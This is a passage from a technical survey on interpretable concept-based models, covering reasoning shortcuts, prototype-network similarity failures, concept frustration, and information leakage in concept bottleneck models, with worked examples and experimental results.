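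A model's concepts do not have to match people's perfectly. People communicate well without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a model that sorts apples needs an aligned concept of red but not of blue. Even perfectly aligned concepts do not guarantee understanding, since a tired or overloaded user can misread an explanation that uses them.

### Correct answers do not fix the concepts

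Suppose a model has to learn two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the answer is c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the concepts is present and 0 otherwise. The label predictor already computes XOR correctly, and the training data contain every combination of the concepts. But nobody has labelled the concepts, so the concept extractor learns only from the answers.

Let α be the mapping from the true pair of concepts to the pair that the extractor predicts. Each of the four true pairs can map to any of four predictions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. A mapping always gives the right answer if it preserves the XOR. The pairs 00 and 11 both give 0, and the pairs 01 and 10 both give 1, so each true pair has two acceptable predictions. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 mappings with perfect task accuracy, only one of which is the intended mapping.

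| Mapping | 00 becomes | 01 becomes | 10 becomes | 11 becomes | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Both concepts negated | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | 100% | 0% |
| Concepts swapped | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | 100% | 50% |
| Answer stored in the first concept | 00 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 100% | 50% |

When the model negates both concepts, every concept prediction is wrong but every answer is right. Correcting only one concept then makes the answer wrong. For example, if the true pair is 01, the model predicts 10 and correctly answers 1. If a person sees that the first concept is absent and changes its score to 0, the pair becomes 00 and the answer becomes 0.

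The negated concepts nevertheless meet both conditions for alignment, because each depends on one human concept and always moves in the opposite direction. Someone with knobs would soon discover the reversal and rename the scores "c₁ absent" and "c₂ absent". Renaming would also fix the swapped mapping and the one that both swaps and negates. In the other 12 mappings, at least one score mixes the two concepts, so renaming would not help. A user who was given the scores' names in advance and has no knobs would be misled by 15 of the 16 mappings.

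Extra information in training can rule some of these mappings out.

| Addition to training | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Reconstructing the input from the concepts | 4 |
| A second task, "are both concepts present?" | 4 |
| One shared extractor, applied to each concept's part of the input | 2 |
| Labels for c₁ on every example | 1 |

Reconstruction requires different true pairs to have different predictions, which in this example leaves exactly the four mappings that renaming could correct. The second task determines the predictions for 00 and 11 but still lets the model confuse 01 with 10.

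If each concept has its own part of the input, such as a separate picture, the same extractor can be used for both. It must treat both pictures alike, so it can either predict both concepts correctly or negate both. Always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would give wrong answers. A concept label on one picture would be enough to decide between the two possible mappings.

Labelling c₁ on every example is enough to determine c₂, because if c₁ and the answer are both right, c₂ must be right too. Labelling one concept is not enough when more concepts are unknown. If the answer is the XOR of three concepts, 4⁸ = 65,536 mappings give perfect answers, and labelling one concept on every example still leaves 2⁸ = 256.

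### The theory of reasoning shortcuts

XOR is a small example of a reasoning shortcut, in which a model fits the training answers as well as possible using concepts that do not have their intended meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use this term in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, which studies neuro-symbolic models. These models combine a learned concept extractor with fixed, human-written logical rules, which serve as the label predictor, f.

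One example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A model that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops every time it should. The programmers named one variable "pedestrian" and another "red light", but nothing in the training makes the variables represent those things.

The theory makes three main assumptions. The concepts, together with independent matters of style such as handwriting, determine the image. The concepts can be recovered from the image. And the concepts determine the answer, according to rules that are correct. Under these assumptions, the number of deterministic mappings that fit the training data perfectly is

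Σ_α 1[ f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in the training data ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The intended mapping always counts, so any total above one means that shortcuts exist. For common models based on probabilistic logic, two such mappings are enough to create infinitely many, because any blend of the two also fits.

The number of ways a model can misread concepts and still get the labels right depends on the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the design of the extractor. More data reduces this number only if it contains new combinations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to read handwritten digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If one extractor reads all the digits, it can read the 4 as any number from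 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as 9 minus that number. Similarly, it can read the 3 as any number from 0 to 5, as long as it reads the 2 as 5 minus that number. This gives 10 × 6 = 60 ways to get both sums right, only one of which reads every digit correctly.

Training on all pairs of digits removes this freedom, because a pair of fours has to add up to 8. But that works only if the extractor processes each digit separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that an extractor that processes both at once can label every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2.

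Checking in advance whether a set of rules rules out shortcuts is hard. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no fast method works for every task unless P = NP. They also give a procedure that adds constraints until only one mapping remains, though finding the smallest such set of constraints is also hard.

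#### Do models take the shortcuts?

The count shows only that a model could learn the wrong concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested whether models do by training three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on the three-concept version of XOR, with every combination in the data. They kept 30 successful runs of each kind, and all had learned a shortcut. On sums of two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the data, the share of runs that learned a shortcut was between 83% and 100%. The share fell to zero on both tasks when the researchers disentangled the models, so that each predicted concept depended only on its own true concept.

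Disentanglement was not enough when the data left out some combinations of digits. In another test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model could then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. The F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most cases of each kind and raises few false alarms, was between 85% and 99% for the answers but below 1% for the digits.

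No single remedy solved this for all three models. Adding concept labels raised the F1 score for the digits to 21.5% in one model and made no real difference in the others. Combining the labels with an entropy penalty, which encourages a model to use all the digits about equally often, raised it to 88% and 99% in two models but only 42% in the third. Learning a second task worked better where the researchers tried it. Models that saw only three pairs of digits got none of the digits right when they learned only addition, and some right when they learned only multiplication. When they learned both, the F1 score was at least 98%.

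The most realistic test used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and rules that linked them to actions such as stopping or turning left. Training with concept labels raised the model's F1 score for concepts from 39% to 61% but lowered its score for actions from 71% to 68%. In many scenes where the car could turn left, poor labels marked the concepts needed to justify the turn as absent, and the model learned to predict them as absent.

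#### What concept labels can guarantee

According to the theory, if people label every concept on every possible combination and the extractor fits those labels perfectly, only the intended mapping remains. The researchers add that labelling on this scale is often impractical.

The result also assumes that style is independent of the concepts, so it does not cover the confounds that cause ordinary shortcuts, such as a branch that usually appears behind black-winged birds. Even with complete labels, the extractor may therefore detect a concept from the wrong evidence.

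*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that when the data fit several meanings of a concept, a model should avoid false confidence by assigning equal probability to each. In the XOR problem with a shared extractor, this would give every concept a probability of 0.5. One existing way to approach this is to train several deliberately different extractors and combine their predictions. The user can then see that the concepts remain unknown.

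### When the model learns the rules too

Learning the right concepts is harder for a CBM than for the car, because the CBM isn't given the rules. It learns the label predictor from the same data as the concepts, so errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) extends the theory to this case.

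Their standard for success is looser than an exact match. A model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and reversible relabelling, such as negation, and its label predictor undoes those changes before applying the right rule. Any other model that fits the training data perfectly has learned a joint reasoning shortcut.

In the two-concept XOR problem, 168 combinations of extractor and label predictor get every answer right if the predictor can be any function of the two scores, compared with 16 if the predictor is fixed. Only eight of the 168 have the intended semantics. The gap grows quickly with the size of the problem. For deciding whether two digits from 0 to 4 have an odd sum, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the predictor is fixed and about 100,000 when the predictor can vary too.

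They also prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics. The proof relies on assumptions like those of the earlier theory. It also assumes that the label predictor never becomes more confident in an answer when the extractor spreads probability across different sets of concepts. They show that this added assumption holds for several popular designs, but not for concept-based models in general.

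Experiments agreed with the theory. Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts if the model reads them separately, and most of the models learned both the digits and the rule. On the odd-or-even task, all the models had F1 scores of at least 0.90 for the answers but at most 0.49 for the digits, even one given the correct rule. Most merged different digits into a few concepts, since the task only requires knowing whether each digit is odd. Reconstruction and entropy penalties did not improve the concepts. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent altered copies of an image alike, reduced the merging but did not make the concepts more accurate.

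A further experiment separates the effect of concept labels from the effect of teaching the rule. A CBM was trained on pairs with two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. A simple shortcut fits these data by scoring each digit 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second score from the first. This gives the correct answers for the three kinds of training pair (0, 0 and 1), but −1 for the missing kind. The table gives the F1 score for the answers, from 0 to 1.

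| Extra supervision | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Label predictor trained on true digits and their answers | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept extractor trained on digit labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no extra supervision, the model got almost every new pair wrong. Complete digit labels taught the extractor to recognise the digits, but did not teach the label predictor how to handle an even digit followed by an odd one. Teaching the rule alone did not help either, because the extractor could still learn other concepts. Only combining the two worked, and even then the label predictor scored just 0.69 when given the true digits of the new pairs.

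The same problem can arise in an ordinary CBM with complete labels. If two concepts, such as a black wing and a black tail, nearly always occur together, the label predictor can rely on either. The training data do little to favor the one an expert would use.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

Part-prototype networks have no concept labels and rely on a person to see what a prototype has in common with a new image. As evidence that people can do this, Chen and colleagues found the image patches closest to each prototype. For one prototype they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They reported that a prototype's nearest patches generally all showed the same concept.

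Those patches came from the same collection of photographs, so they may have shared more than a person could see. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person does. They tested both directions of this condition.

In one experiment, researchers took correctly classified bird images from CUB and added noise designed to make a prototype match a different part of the image. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, too little for people to notice. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head that had matched the head now matched the stomach even more strongly. The predicted species stayed correct. The researchers then attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 images. They shifted at least one match to a different part of the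 image in 99.5% of the images for one network and 93% for another.

Such noise does not occur by accident, so this experiment shows only what is possible. The other experiment is closer to ordinary conditions. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the species at random and saved their images with strong JPEG compression, as might happen if a dataset combined several sources. Three networks trained on these data classified 80–82% of the test images correctly when images of the same species were compressed, but only 45–50% when no images were. Removing the compression could sharply reduce the similarity between a prototype and the matching part of a bird, although the two versions of the image looked almost the same to a person.

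The researchers had changed the image compression but not the bird, so a score that measured what its name, "this bird's head," describes should have stayed the same. The network's explanation did not reveal the problem, because it showed two heads side by side whether the match came from the shape of the head or from traces of compression.

Both problems had partial remedies. Compressing random training images from every species brought accuracy to 75–78% on both kinds of test image and made the similarity scores steadier. Training on noisy images reduced the noise attack's success rate to about 30%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototypes altogether. They think the risk is greatest in fields such as medical imaging, where people are less able to notice that a match makes no sense.

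### When the vocabulary is incomplete

Learned concepts may also differ from a person's because the person's own list of concepts lacks something important, a possibility that Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) consider in *Concept frustration*.

In one thought experiment, a traveller believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, her distance to the North Pole and her distance to the South Pole. She expects one to rise when the other falls. But if she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both poles. She lacks the concept of depth, and without it her two concepts seem to contradict each other.

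Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration and define it by signs. Take two known concepts, r and l, and a feature j that a network has found without labels. Let Z_rl measure how similar the two known concepts are inside the model, from −1 to 1, and let S_rj and S_lj measure how similar each is to the feature. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj).

In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, so Z is negative. Intensity is positively associated with both, so the product of the two S values is positive and the signs conflict. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the predicted answer. Ordinary geometric similarity, which ignores the answer, did not reliably detect frustration.

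The researchers trained jointly optimised CBMs on 600 artificial datasets in which they could control whether an unlabelled concept opposed the relationship between the labelled ones. When it did, the CBMs were less accurate, both in their answers and in the labelled concepts. An ordinary network was about as accurate whether the unlabelled concept opposed or reinforced that relationship, so the conflict had made the labelled concepts harder to learn without making the task itself harder.

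They also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns in CUB. In each, they trained one CBM on two concepts and another on the same two plus the missing third. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two. The evidence is thin because the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488 in both tasks). The researchers also picked sets of three concepts they knew were in conflict, so the test shows that supplying a known missing concept can help, but not that the method can discover an unknown one.

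If frustration is common, the right response to a mismatch will sometimes be to add to the person's vocabulary. The flat-earth traveller's model would not match her idea of how the two distances relate, however long she retrained it on them.

### Why the mismatch appears on new data

A reasoning shortcut satisfies f(α(c)) = f(c) only for the combinations of concepts in the training data and the rule f used in training. Ordinary test data have the same combinations and follow the same rule, so a model with the shortcut still answers correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that the shortcut is harmless if people need only accurate answers under those conditions.

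A new rule can break the equation, just as a new combination did when an even digit was followed by an odd one. Suppose that engineers move the concept extractor from the self-driving car to an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass a red light in an emergency. The extractor still classifies pedestrians as red lights, so in an emergency the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road. The mistake matters now because the ambulance's rules, unlike the car's, treat pedestrians and red lights differently.

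The XOR model with both concepts negated fails in the same way. If someone reuses its concepts to decide whether both are present, the output is yes when neither is and no when both are. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every possible input appeared in its training data.

Further training can spread the error. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a car whose concept of a red light includes pedestrians. When the car later learns about stop signs, it may come to treat them as red lights too, since they also mean "stop". A wrong concept can also undermine formal verification. Engineers might prove that a vehicle always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is present, but the proof does not protect pedestrians if the concept does not respond to them.

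People can detect the mismatch from the explanations before any of this happens. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light, and anyone who checks the camera image can see that the report is wrong.

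## Do concept labels keep other information out of the concepts?

Concept labels rule out many mismatches that arise when a network learns its concepts from the answers alone. But a label specifies only whether a concept is present, and a CBM's score is usually a probability. Scores of 0.99 and 0.8 both count as "present", yet the label predictor can use the difference. This is called leakage, and it can happen even when every concept prediction is correct.

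### Correct concepts with a code inside them

Suppose a CBM has to tell apart four equally common species using one concept, "black wing". Species A and B have black wings, and species C and D do not.

| Species | Black wing? | Concept score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.99 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | No | 0.01 | 0 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%. The concept only narrows the choice to two species, so a label predictor given its true value would be right 50% of the time. But the four scores are all different, and even a linear layer can tell them apart. It can compute 2ts − t² for each species, where s is the photograph's score and t is the species' usual score. The species whose usual score is closest to s then always gets the highest total, so task accuracy is 100%.

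Joint training rewards this code. The scores in the table add about 0.12 per image to the cross-entropy concept loss. Without the extra information, the label predictor can at best give two species a probability of 0.5 each, for a task loss of 0.69. With it, the task loss can fall almost to zero. The code therefore reduces the total loss if λ, the weight on the concept labels, is below about 6. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds. Raising λ makes the differences between the scores smaller, but a code can still reduce the total loss. Scores of 0.999 and 0.99 would add less than 0.01 to the concept loss and would still identify the species.

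A score of 0.8 identifies species B, though it looks like mild doubt about whether the wing is black. If a user sees that the wing is black and sets the score to 1, the label predictor changes its answer from B, which is correct, to A. Confirming the true concept on every photograph would reduce task accuracy from 100% to 50%.

### One bone spur, almost the whole grade

Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of such a code in models trained on real X-rays. They trained CBMs on the knee-grading task with only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared each CBM with a predictor trained on the true value of the same concept. A single concept predicts the grade poorly, so a CBM that used nothing else should have had about the same error as that predictor.

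| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models graded the knee almost as well with one concept as with ten, so they must have relied mostly on information other than the named concept. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that makes CBMs work as intended.

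For each of the ten concepts, the sequential model's error was the same as or slightly lower than that of the predictor with the true concepts. The paper describes the two as similar, but an estimate of a concept should not predict the grade better than the concept's true value does. The small gaps suggest that some information leaked even though the grades had no influence on the concept extractor.

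### Leakage without pressure from the task

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this more clearly in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They sequentially trained a CBM to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Their images contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always absent. A predictor that used the true concept values could only guess, but the CBM got 69% right.

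This happens because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". For example, a nine that resembles a four is likely to get a higher probability for "is 4" than a zero. The probabilities therefore preserve some of the arrangement of the images, which a label predictor can use. Both probabilities correlated strongly with the direction along which the images varied most (−0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5"). That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

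Even meaningless concepts can carry information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues also created random concepts by cutting the space of images in two at random and labelling one side "true". Models with more of these concepts were better at predicting odd or even, and their accuracy approached the 99% that a network reached from the pixels. Probabilities always worked better than yes-or-no values, but the yes-or-no values also became more informative with more concepts.

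A predictive concept score is therefore weak evidence that the concept itself matters. A model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease do not go together in the data. The amount of leakage can also depend on technical choices, such as the function that produces the scores. In one artificial task, the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, while the predicted scores gave 95.9%, or 89.5% when squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

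Mahinpei and colleagues tested two further remedies. One adds an unlabelled score to the bottleneck, meant to capture whatever the named concepts leave out. The test task had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. A predictor given the true values of only two concepts had an AUC of 0.875. A joint CBM with labels for the same two reached 0.999, so its scores must have carried information about the third. Adding an unlabelled score did not fix this, because the score did not reliably learn the missing concept. Even in a CBM with labels for all three concepts, each score also predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6 (0.5 would mean no information).

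The other remedy, concept whitening, makes the scores uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its square, even though it determines the square. In a task with three concepts about digits, the researchers could predict any concept from any part of the whitened representation.

### Why strict bottlenecks lose accuracy

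A hard CBM passes only zeros and ones to its label predictor, which is trained on the true concept values. To classify a new image, the model samples many sets of zeros and ones from the extractor's probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. On the four species, it would be right about half the time, which is the highest accuracy possible from "black wing" alone.

Hard CBMs are often less accurate than soft ones, which pass on the concept probabilities themselves. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes the gap to two causes.

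The first is an insufficient set of concepts. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so those two concepts cannot separate them. A soft extractor can get round this by scoring "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs. The concepts are sufficient if

I(y; x | c) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The condition means that the image x reveals nothing more about the answer y to someone who already knows the concepts c.

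The second cause is that the extractor predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurred animal has either fur or scales, with equal probability. Separate probabilities of 0.5 imply a 25% chance that it has both and a 25% chance that it has neither. A soft label predictor can learn what this pair of scores usually means, but a hard one has to work with the impossible combinations.

Havasi and colleagues propose a remedy for each cause. A side-channel adds unlabeled hard concepts that the model learns from the task. An autoregressive extractor predicts the concepts in order from the image and the values it has already drawn, so drawing "fur" can make "scales" very unlikely. They tested the autoregressive extractor on CUB, where the 112 concepts are enough to identify the species.

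| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the joint model almost never got every concept right, yet it was one of the best at identifying the species. Correcting concepts made the joint and sequential soft models worse and the hard models better. The species accuracies are not quite comparable, because the hard models had a more flexible label predictor and trained for at least twice as long.

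To test the side-channel, Havasi and colleagues removed some of the concepts. The side-channel brought the hard model's accuracy back to about that of a joint soft model, and corrections still worked. A user can also average out the side-channel and get an answer based on the named concepts alone. Comparing the two kinds of answer gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

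This is the fraction of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. For the four species, it is one half, because "black wing" provides one of the two bits needed to identify a species.

The remedies have drawbacks. On hospital records, each pass through the training data took 173 seconds with the autoregressive extractor, compared with 27 for an ordinary hard CBM. People may be unable to interpret the side-channel's concepts. Hard concepts can also still carry other information, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed with random yes-or-no concepts.

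### Inputs unlike the training data

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) treats leakage as a failure on unfamiliar inputs. On their account, it occurs when some features vary in training while others stay fixed, and the two groups are statistically related. For example, if a model learns "is 4" and "is 5" only from fours and fives, its scores still respond to threes, because digits share shapes. More labels for fours and fives do not help, because the better the scores capture those digits, the more they can reveal about related ones.

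A GlanceNet therefore tries to detect and reject unfamiliar inputs. It learns a typical set of concept scores for each training class, and it learns to reconstruct the image from its internal representation. It rejects an image if the concept scores are far from those typical of every class or if the reconstruction is poor. The researchers set both limits so that about 95% of the training images pass.

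They repeated the odd-or-even test with models that had learned their concepts from fours and fives only. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect answers. Leakage was about 28% for an ordinary CBM and about 2% for the GlanceNet, which rejected about 85% of the test images.

A second test used dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a plain background. Shape, size and rotation varied in training, but position hardly changed. The test task depended only on position, which none of the concepts described. The CBM had 80% leakage, meaning it got about 90% of the answers right. The GlanceNet rejected nearly every image and had almost no leakage.

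These figures are low partly because the researchers gave each rejected image a random answer. Without the rejection step, the same model leaked about 30% on the digits and 98% on the shapes. The GlanceNet's scores still contained the information, but rejecting the images kept it from being used. Rejection is useful when a model receives a kind of input it was not built for. It would not stop the code for the four species, because those photographs are all like the ones in training.

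### Measuring what leaks

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing the information in the learned scores with the information in the true concepts. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the learned score, cᵢ is the true concept, and H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which measures the total uncertainty about it. For the four species, H(y) is two bits. The score supplies both and the true concept supplies one, so CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If a score is less informative than the true concept, the formula gives zero, because the problem is then poor concept learning and not leakage.

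Their second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), detects information about other concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The subtraction matters because real concepts are often related. A tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, is correlated with its stage, which describes how far it has spread. A score for grade will therefore predict stage to some extent even without leakage, and ICL counts only the excess over that amount.

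Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Two CBMs had 100% concept and task accuracy on a set of artificial images of 3D shapes. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concepts, one model stayed as accurate as before, while the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the model whose accuracy fell.

Parisini and colleagues checked their measures against this loss of accuracy on six artificial datasets. The correlation for CTL ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 and was higher than the correlation for an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, on all six. The correlation for ICL was higher than the earlier measure's on only three. Both new measures were close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be, while the earlier one was not.

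They also used the measures to look for causes of leakage. The first was giving the concept labels too little weight. Increasing this weight, λ, reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero, and very high values made the models fail at the task. The second was representing a concept with more freedom than it needs. Models leaked more when they passed on unbounded numbers instead of probabilities. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers, leaked heavily at every setting.

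The third cause was missing concepts. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. The fourth cause was a label predictor too simple to represent the true rule, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

A simple label predictor can cause leakage even if no concept is missing. For example, a linear layer cannot compute XOR from the true values of two concepts, but joint training can distort the concept scores until the layer can. Suppose the scores are (0, 0) when both concepts are absent, (0.6, 0.6) when both are present, and (0.4, 1) or (1, 0.4) when only one is. They all round to the correct values, but their sum is above 1.3 only when exactly one concept is present. A more flexible label predictor would remove the need for this distortion but would be harder to interpret.

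### A penalty on the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that all these causes share a more basic one. A concept loss trains each score to contain everything about its concept, but doesn't stop it from containing other information. In principle, a score could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly. Reducing the number of scores to 112 therefore does not ensure that they carry information about only 112 concepts.

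Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty that makes each score predictable from its concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The scores are on a scale comparable to log-odds, where the probabilities 0.99 and 0.8 for species A and B become about 4.6 and 1.4. The penalty would pull both towards 3. The model also adds random noise to each score, which blurs any small differences that remain.

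This also means that a correction in a Minimal CBM can use the target itself as the concept's score. In the ordinary CBMs of Koh and colleagues, a concept that is certainly present would have an infinite score before conversion to a probability, so they used the 95th percentile of the training scores instead. A leaky score has no single correct value for "present", since A and B need different ones.

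Almudévar and colleagues tested the penalty by leaving some features out of the concept set and measuring how much information the scores still contained about them. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about the omitted features that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed.

| Dataset | Leaked: CBM | Leaked: strong penalty | Task accuracy: CBM | Task accuracy: strong penalty |
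|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, which contain simple scenes, the penalty removed all the leakage and most of the task accuracy. The named concepts were weak predictors on these datasets, so the CBM's near-perfect answers had relied mainly on other information. On photographs the penalty removed much less, and the researchers acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult with such varied data. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any dataset.

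The ordinary CBMs also kept information that was irrelevant to the task. In Shapes3D, their scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation. The penalty reduced this to zero, even at its weakest setting. Leakage is therefore partly a by-product of how networks process images, and doesn't always improve the answer.

### The case for keeping some leakage

A model that loses three-quarters of its accuracy is of little use, even if no other information leaks into its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will require. The model must then get the missing information elsewhere, and the important question is whether it does so in a controlled way.

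On this account, leakage is benign if each concept's representation has a part that a correction changes and a residual that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold. The first, sufficiency, is that the residual contains everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the named concepts, or I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), where r is the residual. The second, localisation, is that the part a correction changes is as informative about the answer as the concept itself. The code for species A and B fails because a single number carries both the concept and the species, so a correction overwrites both.

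To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures task error after replacing every concept score with its true value:

L_int = average of TaskLoss(f(c, r(x)), y).

The label predictor f thus learns to combine correct concepts with the residual. Without a residual, this is the same as training f independently.

The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. One model, a hybrid CBM trained with the new loss, had 500 unlabelled scores alongside the 22 named ones. It identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM without the extra scores. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and the hybrid model responded better to corrections.

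Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five scores with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared about as many, 4.5. Without the new loss, the hybrid model shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that the hybrid model used the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one. It does not show what the other 500 scores contributed, although they must account for most of the 26-percentage-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its answers with an incomplete set of concepts. The second point is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species. But a strict CBM, unlike the hybrid model, fully reveals what its own answer depended on, even when that answer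 is wrong.

### When a correct correction makes things worse

The defence of leakage relies on corrections continuing to work. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that the two conditions do not guarantee this. Correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount, however closely the model meets the sufficiency condition and even if it meets the localisation condition exactly.

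For example, suppose that wing colour alone determines the species, and that an extractor gets the colour wrong whenever the wing is in shadow. An unlabelled score records whether there is a shadow. The label predictor learns to reverse the colour score when there is one, so its answers are always right. If a user then corrects a wrong colour score, the shadow score stays the same, so the label predictor reverses the corrected value and gives the wrong answer. If the shadows are unrelated to the species, this model meets both conditions exactly.

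The loss L_int would discourage this model, because it trains the label predictor on corrected colours. But it covers only the case where every concept is correct. A user with 50 concepts to check will probably correct only a few, leaving a mixture of true values and the model's estimates.

Verghese and colleagues tested such partial corrections on CUB. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid CBMs on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average task loss rose above its starting value at any point. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss on average, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful.

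They then added another loss that penalises any increase in task error when one more concept becomes correct. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while task accuracy stayed at about 78%. The 91.2% figure overstates the practical danger, because an order counted as harmful however slight the increase, and the increases were small on average. Still, the model's behaviour after a full set of corrections did not reliably predict its behaviour after only a few. Corrections tended to do more harm when the concepts were less complete.

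### Which leakage misleads people?

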